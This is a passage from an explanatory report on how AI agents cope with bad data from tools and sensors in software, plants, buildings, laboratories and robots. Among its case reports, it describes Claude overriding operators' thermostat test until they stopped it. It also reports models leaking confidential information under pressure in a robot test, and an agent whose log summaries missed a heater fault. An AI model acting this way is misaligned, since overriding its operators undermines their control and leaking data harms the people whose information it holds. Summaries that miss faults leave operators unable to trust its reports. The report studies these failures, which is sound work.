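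Persistent bad data can also be worse than none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (June 2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions that required several searches, and scored how closely its answers matched the correct ones. It scored 65.8 with good search results, 52.7 when searches returned no evidence and 2.8 when they always returned misleading text. Qwen2.5 7B scored 44.8, 22.3 and 4.7 in the same conditions, but recovered to 39.1 when good results followed an early misleading one. They found that rejecting bad evidence helped only if the agent had a reliable alternative. The drone scheduler lacked one, so losses rose when its software replaced false reports with stale ones.

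### Do stronger models trust tools more?

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that stronger models defer more to their tools. Qwen2.5 models sorted research papers into 40 subjects with the help of a graph neural network, a program that uses the citations between papers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the same answer as the network in 60% of cases, the 3-billion-parameter model in 97% and the 7-billion-parameter model in 98%. The network could also supply a score indicating when its answer might be wrong, but in 83% of cases the 7-billion-parameter model made only one call and accepted the answer without requesting the score.

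Much of this deference was reasonable. For papers that mostly shared a subject with those they were linked to, the network was right 71% of the time, compared with 42% for the largest model alone. The smallest of the three models lost accuracy when it disagreed with the network, so its lower agreement partly reflected mistakes. Another agent that could look up the subjects of linked papers reached 81%, but the agent with the network did not have that lookup tool. Wang and Vemuri therefore show that better models followed the network more closely, but not that they rejected better evidence available to them.

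In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models usually adopted fewer wrong results. The larger Qwen3 model without reasoning adopted 37.9% of the wrong code outputs, compared with 52.2% for the smaller one. One exception was GPT-OSS, whose 120-billion-parameter version adopted 58.0%, compared with 54.6% for the 20-billion-parameter version. Sonnet 5 did better than Haiku 4.5 on the mathematics problems, but only by a few trials.

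More capable models have also had this problem. Yang and colleagues also gave 90 search questions to Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, running each question once. The models adopted 49 to 59% of the plausible wrong results. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they still adopted 33 to 40%. All four models have successors, so these rates may not apply to the leading models of December 2026.

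The studies also disagree about whether reasoning helps. In Yang and colleagues' tests, reasoning reduced the larger Qwen3 model's adoption of wrong code outputs from 37.9% to 19.2%. When Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from their four agents, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But when Kraishan compared three reasoning models with versions that did not reason, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, though they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the model mentioned it in its reply, so the reasoning models may have noticed more faults than they reported, as the Qwen3 models did in the arithmetic test.

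### From software tools to sensors

An agent that acts on sensor readings often has better ways to check its data than a software agent does. A search result that names the wrong chancellor contains no sign of the error. But a tank's level reading has to be consistent with its flow readings, and the agent can test the level gauge by closing the inlet and checking that the reading changes as expected.

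Comparing a reading with the flows can also reveal that it came from the wrong instrument. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example by requesting the weather in Manchester instead of London. In 1,085 pairs of runs with seven older models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. An agent that requested the level of tank 4 instead of tank 3 would also get a valid number, but it would probably not match the flows of tank 3.

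*ToolGate* (2026) examined an agent that could see an image and also call tools to analyse it. In 309 cases, the agent's answer was right before the call and the tool's output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%), though this rate is uncertain because two automated rounds of labelling disagreed on 35% of the cases. A robot with a camera might similarly keep most of its correct judgements when its distance sensor is faulty.

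Physical agents have less time to check their data. In ToxicBench, Tao and Yin's most elaborate checking method averaged 40 seconds per task, compared with 17 for a single attempt. In the extra 23 seconds, the level in a tank filling at 3 cm a minute would rise about 1 cm, which is harmless, but a drone flying at 10 m/s would travel 230 m.

Software agents can also usually correct a mistake before it matters. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor returned a doubtful answer to the agent, which could revise it and submit it again. An agent controlling a tank may already have acted on a faulty reading by the time a correct one arrives. For example, if a faulty gauge showed a high level, the agent might have opened a drain and lost liquid it could not recover.

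## Language models in industrial plants and buildings

Several companies announced AI agents for factories and chemical plants in 2026, but little public evidence shows how these agents handle bad readings. In most published examples, the agent explains a problem or recommends a response, and a person decides what to do. A few systems send settings or commands to equipment themselves.

Four of the six examples in the table below are commercial. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* announces agents that look for problems in chemical plants. NVIDIA (2026) describes a design for agents that investigate factory defects. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) covers a system for control rooms. Siemens has announced an agent for engineers who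 program plants. The other two are research systems, one in an office and one on a laboratory production line.

| System | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ControlRooms | Explains problems and recommends remedies | Product announcement; the company reports use at over 30 plants |
| NVIDIA Factory Operations Blueprint | Explains defects, recommends fixes and directs transport robots | Product announcement, early access |
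| Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent | Explains, checks and writes control logic | Product announcement |
| Honeywell Experion Cognition | Recommends actions and makes automated decisions | Pilot at one petrochemical site |
| Office-in-the-Loop | Writes heating and cooling settings | Pilot, about 7.5 weeks in one office |
| Stuttgart production system | Writes commands to conveyors and a robot arm | Laboratory prototype |

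No system in the table is in documented operation, meaning long-term use with published results. ControlRooms comes closest, but the number of plants is the company's own figure and does not measure how well the agents work.

### What the companies offer

ControlRooms says its software learns how thousands of process variables normally move together and reports departures from that pattern before ordinary alarms go off. Another agent then suggests a remedy based on engineering documents and operating procedures. In its announcement, the company promises fewer false positives but gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. It also doesn't say whether the system can tell a faulty sensor from a real change in the process, although either would disturb the normal pattern.

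These rates matter especially in a large plant. If a detector checked each of 5,000 instruments once an hour, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 120 false alarms a day.

In NVIDIA's design, a language model acts as a factory manager and assigns work to specialised agents. For example, when an optical inspection system on a circuit board assembly line reports a defect, one agent inspects the board again, another sends a robot to take it for rework, and a third looks for the cause and writes a report. The second inspection could catch a false report before the robot takes away a good board. Developers choose which decisions an operator must review. NVIDIA's headline figures measure money and time, such as cost savings of up to 20% from agents that plan rush orders, not how often the agents misdiagnose a fault.

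Both companies use specialised software to find patterns in the measurements. For example, NVIDIA's agent for finding causes calls a separate tool to analyse time-series data. Kim's results support this choice but also show that a language model may reject a correct diagnosis from a good detector.

Honeywell's system has more authority. The company demonstrated it in a live proof of concept at the Borouge petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and says that its agents detect and correct abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. Honeywell refers to AI models and agents, which may not be language models. A system that corrects abnormal situations automatically could create a real problem by responding to a false reading from a faulty sensor.

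The Siemens agent works with a control system used in the chemical, pharmaceutical, and oil and gas industries. It works before the plant runs, so it has no live readings. It can still affect how the plant responds to a bad reading, because the control logic it writes may check quality flags or ignore them. Li (2026), in *little m*, tested a research agent that drafts mathematical models for process control. It clearly outperformed general-purpose language models on 50 standard scenarios, but the tests measured the quality of the drafts, not how well a plant would run with them.

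### A production line with a digital twin

The University of Stuttgart has published more detail about its system than the companies have about theirs. Its system, described in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024), connects language models to a small production line with conveyors, a storage station and a robot arm. The models connect through a digital twin, software that keeps an up-to-date digital description of the equipment.

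For example, when a proximity sensor detects a carrier at the start of a conveyor, the digital twin adds a line of text to a log, with the time and the source. The agent uses this log and a written operating procedure to reply with a short reason and a command, such as running the conveyor forward for 13 seconds.

The timestamps let a model check whether events happen in the right order and at the right intervals. But the digital twin adds a sensor event only when something changes, so a dead proximity sensor adds nothing to the log. The agent would have to notice that no carrier was detected when one was due, then decide whether the carrier or the sensor was at fault.

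To test the models, a person operated the line by hand while the software recorded the events. This produced 100 pairs, each consisting of a prompt with recent events and the correct command. In 68 of them, the written procedure covered the situation. The other 32 were unexpected events, including missing parts, sensor failures and abnormal requests. These are the results for five models without extra training, with counts calculated from the published percentages:

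| Model | Routine (of 68) | Unexpected (of 32) | All (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68 | 13 | 81 |
| Llama 3 70B | 59 | 16 | 75 |
| Qwen2 72B | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Qwen2 7B | 43 | 22 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 1 | 37 |

GPT-4o made no mistakes on routine events but chose the wrong command for most of the unexpected ones. Qwen2 7B did best on unexpected events despite being one of the smallest models, possibly because many of these events called for the same response, such as alerting a supervisor, which would favour a model that tended to give that response. The published scores do not separate sensor failures from the other unexpected events.

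In a later dissertation on the same system, Xia describes a mistake the model made. A conveyor had failed to move forward, and the correct command was to alert the supervisor. The model instead ran the conveyor backwards for two seconds to clear a possible jam. Human raters gave its reasoning 3 out of 5. Reversing a jammed conveyor is reasonable, but if the conveyor had moved and a sensor had missed it, the command would have sent a part the wrong way.

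After training on the dataset, GPT-4o got all 100 cases right and most of the other models improved greatly. However, the researchers appear to have tested the models on the same cases used for training. The scores are therefore evidence that the models could learn this line's procedures, but not that they could handle a new kind of sensor failure. Xia and colleagues concluded that a model with less than 100% accuracy was not accurate enough for direct control, but suggested that it could propose actions for a person to approve.

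### Heating and cooling in buildings

Buildings are a natural place to try language models, because temperatures change slowly and a poor setting usually causes discomfort rather than an accident. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The review appeared in September 2026 and covers studies from 2023 to March 2026. It excludes preprints and vendors' demonstrations. The table counts the studies by their strongest evidence:

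| Use | Simulation only | Recorded building data | Laboratory or user test | Pilot in a building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Forecasting energy demand | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Building energy models | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 32 |
| Control | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Comfort and occupants | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 30 | 23 | 9 | 4 | 66 |

Of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues rated, only four (6%) tested a language model in a working building, and two of those describe the same office. None reported sustained operation. Neubauer and colleagues rated three studies as close to practical use and the other 63 as research only. One person assigned all the ratings, so another reviewer might have rated some studies differently.

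The office trial, Office-in-the-Loop, is the only control experiment in the review run in a real building. A language model received sensor data, heat maps of the office and occupants' feedback, and chose temperature settings. The researchers reported energy savings of 47.9% when the model worked alone. The review counts the trial as human-in-the-loop because the occupants' feedback acted as a safeguard.

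A faulty sensor can go unnoticed when its error reduces energy use. If a thermometer reads 2 °C too high in winter, the controller heats less, and the lower energy use looks like an improvement. Occupants' complaints about the cold provide independent evidence that the thermometer is wrong.

Neubauer and colleagues also identify six ways in which these systems fail:

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
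| Brittle reasoning | A model names the right fault but gives the wrong cause |
| Errors in generated logic | Code runs but compares a reading with the wrong earlier time |
| Working but incorrect building models | A simulation runs with the wrong floor area or schedule |
| Plausible but unfaithful explanations | A convincing text misstates why a controller acted |
| Slow replies | An agent takes too long to control a fast damper |
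| Dependence on proprietary models | A provider changes a model, so nobody can reproduce the results |

Several of the six failures on the list could contribute to missing a bad reading, though the list does not include that failure itself. Code that uses the wrong time lag would calculate the wrong residual, which could make a healthy sensor look faulty or hide a real fault. Raval and colleagues found something similar to unfaithful explanations in the German power grid experiment, where models justified a controller's mistakes.

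Standard measures such as accuracy, F1 and energy savings do not reveal the first four failure modes. In one of the reviewed studies, training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a fault-diagnosis benchmark from 29.5% to almost 100%, but the model could still give incorrect causes for faults it had labelled correctly. Neubauer and colleagues therefore call for four further kinds of evaluation:

- repeating tests with different prompts and model versions
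- measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy
- checking answers against knowledge of the equipment
- examining failures across the faults and unusual conditions that a building is likely to face.

They also found too little information on cost and speed. Only five studies reported what the model cost to use, from about one cent for a suggested controller adjustment to $17.68 for an analysis of a cooling plant. One system for controlling chillers needed about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough to decide every few minutes which chillers to run but too slow for control loops that respond in less than a second.

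One of the reviewed studies added a bias to a sensor on a laboratory heating and cooling system. An agent based on GPT-4o corrected the bias using a digital twin and ready-made Python tools, which reduced the twin's typical temperature error from 1.04 to 0.30 °C. This shows that a language model with suitable tools can help correct a faulty reading. But the agent's task was calibration, so it did not have to notice the bias while running a building.

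The review found no prototype with an independent watchdog for its sensors. It also found no study in which a language model, without human oversight, issued commands that directly affect safety. Four studies let a model issue low-risk commands on its own, but none was a pilot in a real building. Much of this evidence comes from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the most common models in the review, and newer models might do better.

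### Advice from national agencies

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), joint advice on AI in systems that control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary and covers language models, other machine learning and AI agents.

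The agencies warn that language models can produce plausible but false information, and conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. It can be hard to tell in advance which decisions affect safety. For example, setting the inflow to a tank of flammable solvent is an ordinary production decision if the level reading is right, but the same setting could make the tank overflow if the reading is too low.

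CISA and its partners warn that good, consistent sensor measurements are hard to collect across a large site, and that poor data can reduce safety. They recommend a data integrity programme that covers AI systems. Most of this advice concerns the data used to train models, but an agent built on a well-trained language model can still receive a frozen level reading.

The advice on human oversight is more directly useful against bad readings. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, because problems can grow before operators notice them. They also suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. When a gauge is stuck, looking into the tank gives an operator evidence that the agent's summary can't. The guidance also tells operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur,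 which requires false alarm rates published by the vendor or measured on site.

If an AI system fails or performs too poorly, the agencies want the plant to return to conventional automation or manual control. This works well when the model is at fault, but it may not help when a sensor is, because a conventional controller using that sensor will make the same mistake. The agent's output may also look normal while it acts on a false reading, so nothing would trigger the switch. A plant would need a fallback that does not depend on the suspect sensor, such as closing the inlet until someone checks the level.

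The agencies also recommend designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and gives it no permanent access to the control network. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the equipment through the AI, but it may also prevent an agent from requesting a fresh reading or testing a gauge by briefly closing a valve. Such an agent depends even more on the timestamps and quality flags that arrive with the data.

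### The case for more autonomy

Honeywell and Borouge argue for giving agents more to do. According to Hydrocarbon Processing, Honeywell expects agents to reduce mistakes and downtime and let each operator take on more responsibilities. Experienced operators are retiring, and the company says agents can help less experienced staff run a plant with the knowledge of a veteran. Borouge's chief operating officer also cites performance and competitiveness as reasons.

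The retirement argument is strongest for routine work and weaker for detecting bad readings. A veteran may know that a particular gauge sticks in cold weather, but an agent can use that knowledge only if someone records it. ControlRooms proposes to do this by collecting operators' voice notes. New staff who rely on the agent from the start may never learn to recognise a bad reading themselves. The December 2025 guidance warns of excessive reliance on AI and the loss of manual skills.

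*Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (MIT Technology Review Insights, 2026), an article produced in partnership with the industrial software company AVEVA, cites a survey in which 66% of manufacturers used or planned to use AI agents in their operations. In addition, 40% expected some degree of factory autonomy by 2030. These figures include plans, so they do not measure how many agents already control equipment.

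AVEVA's chief product officer, Rob McGreevy, is more cautious than Honeywell. He expects agents to work mostly as advisers for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only for narrow, highly repetitive tasks, and says the technology needs more testing and validation. The article also describes how the operator's job is changing from approving routine actions one at a time to setting the limits within which an agent may act. This saves time, but it gives operators fewer chances to question a reading.

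The Stuttgart results support McGreevy's distinction between repetitive and unusual tasks, since GPT-4o handled every routine event correctly but fewer than half of the unexpected ones. Xia, however, argues that conventional control is more efficient and reliable for simple, repetitive work, and that language models are most useful when engineers cannot list every situation in advance. If both are right, language models are safest on the tasks where a plant gains least from using them.

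## Reports from laboratories, growing chambers and robots

The companies that sell AI agents for industry have published few details of individual failures. Hobbyists and small research groups have published more, sometimes including the readings the model had at the time. These accounts can show what information a model had and what it could have checked, but for many of them the only evidence is the operator's own description.

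### A room for growing plant cultures

In March 2026, the operator of a home laboratory used Claude to monitor conditions in a room being prepared for growing plants from small pieces of tissue. The operator's TC Lab Blog is the only source for these events. A sensor measured temperature and humidity every 30 seconds. Every 15 minutes, a small computer started Claude Code, which ran Claude Opus 4.6. The model read the recent data, compared them with target ranges of 20–25 °C and 40–70% humidity, and wrote a log entry.

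At first Claude controlled nothing. From 9 March, a short Python program switched a radiator on and off through a smart plug, and Claude could change the program's settings, an arrangement called supervisory control. The room had no cultures in it yet, so the faults harmed no plants.

| Date | What Claude had | What was true | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | 497 readings for "one hour" | They covered about four hours | The operator |
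| 8 March | A photo of a humidity display, which it read as 47% | The display showed 41% | The operator |
| 9 March | A temperature of 18.1 °C | The value was almost seven hours old, and the room was at 20.8 °C | The Python program, then Claude |
| 10 March | A heater status of "on" for about ten hours | The radiator was off | The operator, from the logs |

The first fault was in the database, which compared times as text, one character at a time, according to TC Lab Blog's *The Agent Goes Autonomous*. The stored times had a T between the date and the hour, while the cut-off time had a space. Because T comes after a space in the computer's character order, every reading from the day of the cut-off counted as later than the cut-off. The query ran without error and returned correct values, but they covered the wrong period.

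Claude compared the first and last readings to describe the hourly trend, so a rise of 1 °C over four hours would have looked like a rise of 1 °C in one hour. The model could have caught the error by checking the time of the first reading, or by calculating that one reading every 30 seconds makes 120 an hour. It reported 497 readings without questioning the number, and the operator spotted it in the reports.

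The second fault involved the sensor and a hygrometer with a digital display, which the operator had placed next to it. A camera photographed the hygrometer before each of Claude's checks. According to TC Lab Blog's *The Camera Sees* (2026), Claude did not look at the photos until the operator had changed its instructions three times. The log template had no line for the photo, so Claude left it out. After the operator added one, Claude recorded only the file's size, because its instructions did not allow the tool that opens images. Another rule still required it only to note whether the file existed.

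Once Claude looked at the display, it read the temperature correctly but got the humidity wrong about half the time, because faint unused segments made a 1 look like a 7. These errors made the display seem to read 1.2 percentage points higher than the sensor, when it actually read about 2 points lower. An apparent six-point jump between photos, while the sensor's reading stayed steady, was a clue that Claude had misread the display.

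The operator first told Claude to treat 47 as 41. This helped only partly and would have been wrong whenever the humidity really was 47%. Moving the camera worked better, and Claude read the next 13 photos correctly. The two instruments still differed by 2 to 3 points, and there was no way to tell from anything in the room which was right. With the sensor at 42%, the display might show 39%, which is below the target range.

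In the third fault, a loose wire stopped the sensor from sending data at 16:50, and the last value stayed in the system. According to TC Lab Blog's *Closing the Loop* (2026), the Python program rejected any reading more than five minutes old and kept the heater off. At 23:40 it reported that the temperature reading was 24,605 seconds old. Claude also reported a stale reading and judged that the program had behaved correctly.

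Claude's task included reviewing the program's log, which already marked the reading as stale, although the operator describes this as two independent systems reaching the same conclusion. Claude's entries from earlier that evening, which the blog post does not include, would be better evidence, because Claude should have run about 27 times on the same old value before the program rejected that value.

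The operator also writes that the old reading would have turned the heater on needlessly, but the room was below 22.6 °C, the temperature under which the program turned the heater on. The danger was that the heater would never have turned off, because the reading would have stayed at 18.1 °C however warm the room became.

The fourth fault was in the equipment. A housemate turned off the radiator at its own switch, while the Shelly smart plug correctly reported that it was supplying power. The temperature fell from 22.8 °C at 10:00 to 20.1 °C ten hours later, according to TC Lab Blog's *The Shelly Problem* (2026). The radiator normally ran for 15 minutes, then stayed off for 15, but that day the log showed no "off" command for more than ten hours.

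Claude was reviewing this log every 15 minutes, but the operator's account mentions no warning from it about the heater. Its summary of the day described the fall in temperature as part of a "diurnal pattern" and counted only humidity warnings. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they asked for a sentence on the daily pattern and for warnings when a value left its range, and the temperature stayed within its range.

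The operator suggests raising an alarm if the heater has been on for an hour and the room has not become warmer, a simple rule that would have caught the fault. The plug could also measure power, which would have been zero, but the software was not saving those measurements. The operator later added them.

Claude did intervene on another occasion, when nothing was wrong. TC Lab Blog's *Why Plants Grow in the Dark* (2026) describes how the operator and a friend set the thermostat to 30 °C to test the heater. Within about a minute, Claude classified the setting as dangerous and changed it back, and the two had to stop the agent to finish the test. The false alarm was sensible, because Claude knew the upper limit was 25 °C and had not heard about the test.

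### A tomato plant

Martin DeVido, a developer in Boise, Idaho, put Claude in charge of a tomato plant from 24 November 2025 to 4 March 2026. According to *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, Claude received the air temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide level, soil moisture and leaf temperature every 15 to 30 minutes. It could then operate a light, a heat mat, two fans, a water pump and a humidifier. dri.es' *Claude is growing a tomato plant* describes a setup with two soil probes, a camera and no human backup.

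On day 34, a software error in the Arduino, a small controller board, shut the system down. When Claude came back online, every device was off and the plant was wilting in the dark. Claude turned on the light, the heat mat and a fan, and watered the plant. The leaves recovered, and by day 100 the plant had six to eight ripe tomatoes.

It is unclear how long the failure lasted. Claude wrote in a thread at the end of the project that it had 13 minutes to save the plant, but its closing journal mentions 14 hours of darkness. Both could be true if the system was down for 14 hours and the rescue took 13 minutes. HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement* reports that the AI detected the problem and quickly restored the equipment, and Vedhathiri's *AI Kept a Tomato Plant Alive Without Human Support* gives a similar account. Neither mentions the 14 hours.

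If Claude was offline too, it found the results of the failure only afterwards. At one check every half hour, 14 hours would mean 28 missed checks. A separate alarm, set to go off if the system failed to send a signal every half hour, could have alerted a person much sooner.

The accounts also omit what happened to the sensors. If the failed board had kept sending its last values, Claude would have received readings typical of a healthy plant, and only the camera would have shown the dark tent and drooping leaves. As reported, the failure was obvious by the time Claude saw it, so the rescue is not evidence that Claude can recognise a false reading.

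### A robot that could not dock

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a real wheeled robot in October 2025. The robot had a camera, a lidar and a map of the building. At each step, the model used a tool to drive, turn, go to a point on the map, take a photo, view the map, check the battery, dock, wait or exchange messages with people. The six tasks were all parts of delivering butter to someone, and each model attempted each task five times. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, using the same tools.

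| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 100% |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% |
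| Make the whole delivery | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding in 40% of its attempts, compared with 95% for the humans. The task in which the user had moved tested how models handle stale information. The map showed where the user normally sat, and the model had to see through the camera that the place was empty, then ask or look elsewhere. All six models failed this task every time. The scores don't show how many models saw the empty place and ignored it, and how many never looked.

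Looking more closely was sometimes risky. Claude Opus 4.1 tentatively identified the right bag, turned the robot to get a better view, lost its bearings and gave up. In another case, a model moved the robot towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove it over the edge. A robot may therefore need a safe way to check uncertain observations, such as asking a person.

The docking incident happened earlier, while the researchers were still developing the test. The robot's battery was running low and its charging dock had malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5 repeatedly received an instruction to dock. Its input showed that the battery was at 19%, with a voltage of 14.11 V and a current of −0.91 A, and that each attempt had timed out. The negative current meant the battery was draining.

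In its first replies, the model sensibly recommended that a person look for obstacles and check whether the dock had power, which was close to the real cause. The next message only repeated the instruction. After more than 20 attempts, the model was writing pages of mock error messages, jokes and song lyrics. It labelled each reading "memory_corruption", although nothing in the published exchange suggests that the robot's memory was faulty.

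One of the lyrics, "Every reading stays the same", was a useful observation, because a draining battery should slowly lose charge and its voltage and current would normally vary a little. The status data may have been stale, the attempts may have been too close together for the values to change, or the model may have copied the numbers from its earlier replies. The model did not treat the repetition as evidence of anything, though it could have waited a few minutes and requested the status again.

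Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the breakdown with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 did nothing more dramatic than use more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge.

The incident gave the researchers the idea for another test, in which they let the battery run down, made models believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the laptop, possibly without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the screen but revealed where the laptop was. The researchers were studying whether pressure would make the models leak information. They do not report whether either model tried to check the charger.

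### Scientific tools and laboratory safety

Laboratory agents also depend on databases, which can return incomplete data without an error message, as the one in the plant-culture room did. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such problems in 15 biology databases and computing tools (no instruments) that an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite could call. They defined a failure as silent if the call appeared to work, the result was inadequate for the task and nothing disclosed the problem.

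The researchers confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases (46%). They had built the cases around suspected problems, so this rate does not measure how often the tools fail in ordinary use.

Most of the failures arose before the data reached the model. The researchers traced 52 to the databases' programming interfaces and 25 to wrappers, the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, left out the field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. A connector that removes the quality flag from a sensor reading causes a similar problem.

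The agent could also misunderstand data that arrived intact. ChIP-Atlas, a genomics database, gives a score defined as

score = −10 × log₁₀(q)

where a smaller q means stronger statistical evidence. A score of 50 therefore means that q is 0.00001. The agent treated the score as a general measure of confidence, which is like reading feet as metres. Singh and colleagues also observed that the agent generally reported open errors, such as a failed login, but often did not mention that a result might be incomplete. They did not count how often this happened.

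Research on laboratory safety has concentrated on hazards other than bad sensor data. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. In 164 tasks, the models had to recognise dangers such as incompatible chemicals or hard-to-see glassware and plan a safe response, which could mean refusing the task. GPT-5.2 scored 76.4% on multiple-choice questions but 53.7% when it had to identify the hazards and plan the response in its own words. Humans scored 92.0% and 87.3%. The pictures were genuine, so the tasks did not test whether models would doubt false data.

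*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn written safety rules into software checks on a robot's actions. In a simulated laboratory, unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of cases when a model without special training translated the rules, and in 23.8% with the full method. The checks took each container's contents and temperature directly from the simulator. In a real laboratory, a check that stops heating at 80 °C would let a liquid reach 95 °C if the thermometer read 15 degrees too low. The researchers say that sensor noise and calibration errors, among other things, still need testing on real robots.

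*LabGuard* and *LABSHIELD* thus do not test false instrument readings. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, does list sensor failures that corrupt the system's picture of the laboratory as a hazard. But its main safety filter relies on sensors too. The filter changes the AI's command as little as possible while keeping

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here h is the distance to a safety limit, and γ sets how fast the system may approach it. In the 3-metre tank, h is the distance between the water and the 2.50 m limit. If γ is 0.1 per minute and the level is 2.40 m, h is 10 cm and the water may rise by at most 1 cm a minute. If the level sensor is stuck at 2.00 m, the filter calculates that h is 50 cm and allows 5 cm a minute. It would keep allowing this as the tank filled, and the water could reach the rim in 12 minutes.

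### The limits of case reports

Neither growing project had a control group. DeVido grew only one plant, so the project can't show whether Claude did better than a timer and a moisture switch would have. In the plant-culture room, the share of readings in which both temperature and humidity were suitable rose from 22.9% to 96.7% after the operator installed the thermostat. But the Python program did the switching, and TC Lab Blog does not compare the program's results with and without Claude.

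The operators also judged their own systems. The plant-culture operator rated Claude's decisions as correct in all 61 cycles of the first 17 hours, although some of the hourly trends from those hours covered the wrong period. DeVido had a financial interest in the tomato plant's fame. Semafor reports that a cryptocurrency fans based on the plant had a market value of $1 million and that it funds his further work. That interest is a reason to want independent records of the day-34 failure, though it doesn't make his account false.

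All these reports omit failures that nobody noticed. For example, if an agent detects two of ten bad readings and the operator finds three more in the logs, the other five go unreported. The detection rate calculated from the published record would then be 40% (two of five), when the true rate is 20% (two of ten).

Some failures in the plant-culture project nearly went unnoticed. The database error had existed since the operator first wrote the server software, and it was discovered only because Claude happened to mention the number of readings. The operator could correct the false 47% only because the software had saved the photos, and most sensors produce no image to compare with the log.

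## Checks placed around the model

In several of the software-agent tests, a model detected a wrong value and used it anyway. Ordinary software can prevent this, because it controls what enters the prompt and which of the model's commands reach the equipment. But it can stop only errors that a check detects, and most checks sometimes reject good data.

### Before a reading enters the prompt

Range, rate and age checks need only a few lines of code. In the plant-culture room, a five-minute age limit kept the radiator off after the sensor's wire came loose. Bahi and Masrur tested range and rate limits in their simulated power grid, but on messages from AI agents rather than on sensor readings. At a setting that gave false alarms on 1% of good messages, the limits caught 72% of the wrong ones. GridAnchor, a far more complicated detector, caught 81%.

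Software can also pass on quality flags. *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric for Near-Real-Time, Cloud-Replicated Closed-Loop Manufacturing Process Control* (2026) describes a factory data system in which every JSON reading has a quality flag and a timestamp in milliseconds. *LAP* (2026) proposes a protocol for laboratory instruments in which results also include the measurement uncertainty and a reference to the instrument's calibration.

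A flag has no effect if the model ignores it, as models largely did with the reliability labels in Yang and colleagues' tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably reported explicit errors, which suggests that software should remove a stale value and send an error in its place:

```json
{"level": null, "status": "error",
 "reason": "last reading is 20 minutes old, limit is 5"}
```

### Correcting a doubtful measurement

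Removing a reading leaves the agent without a value. In July 2026, Zong and colleagues published a method that estimates the correct value from other instruments. Choosing those instruments is difficult. Ordinary reconstruction often picks ones whose readings have moved together in the past, but two readings can move together because they share a faulty instrument. The plant's documents may show a shared instrument that can't be identified from the readings alone.

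The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads the documents once, before the system starts. For each variable, it describes how the plant measures it, what role it plays in the process and which other variables could provide independent evidence. An embedding model turns each description into 128 numbers so software can compare the descriptions. The language model never receives live readings and does not decide which ones are wrong.

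While the plant runs, numerical software handles each variable in four steps:

1. It calculates a reference value from recent readings of other variables. The descriptions determine which variables count, and data from normal operation determine the exact weights.
2. It measures the gap between the reading and the reference, relative to the usual gap.
3. It subtracts the median gap of the other variables. If many variables depart from their references together, the process itself has probably changed.
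4. It corrects the reading only if the remaining gap is larger than 95% of those in normal operation.

The corrected value is

x_c = (1 − ηa)x + ηa x*

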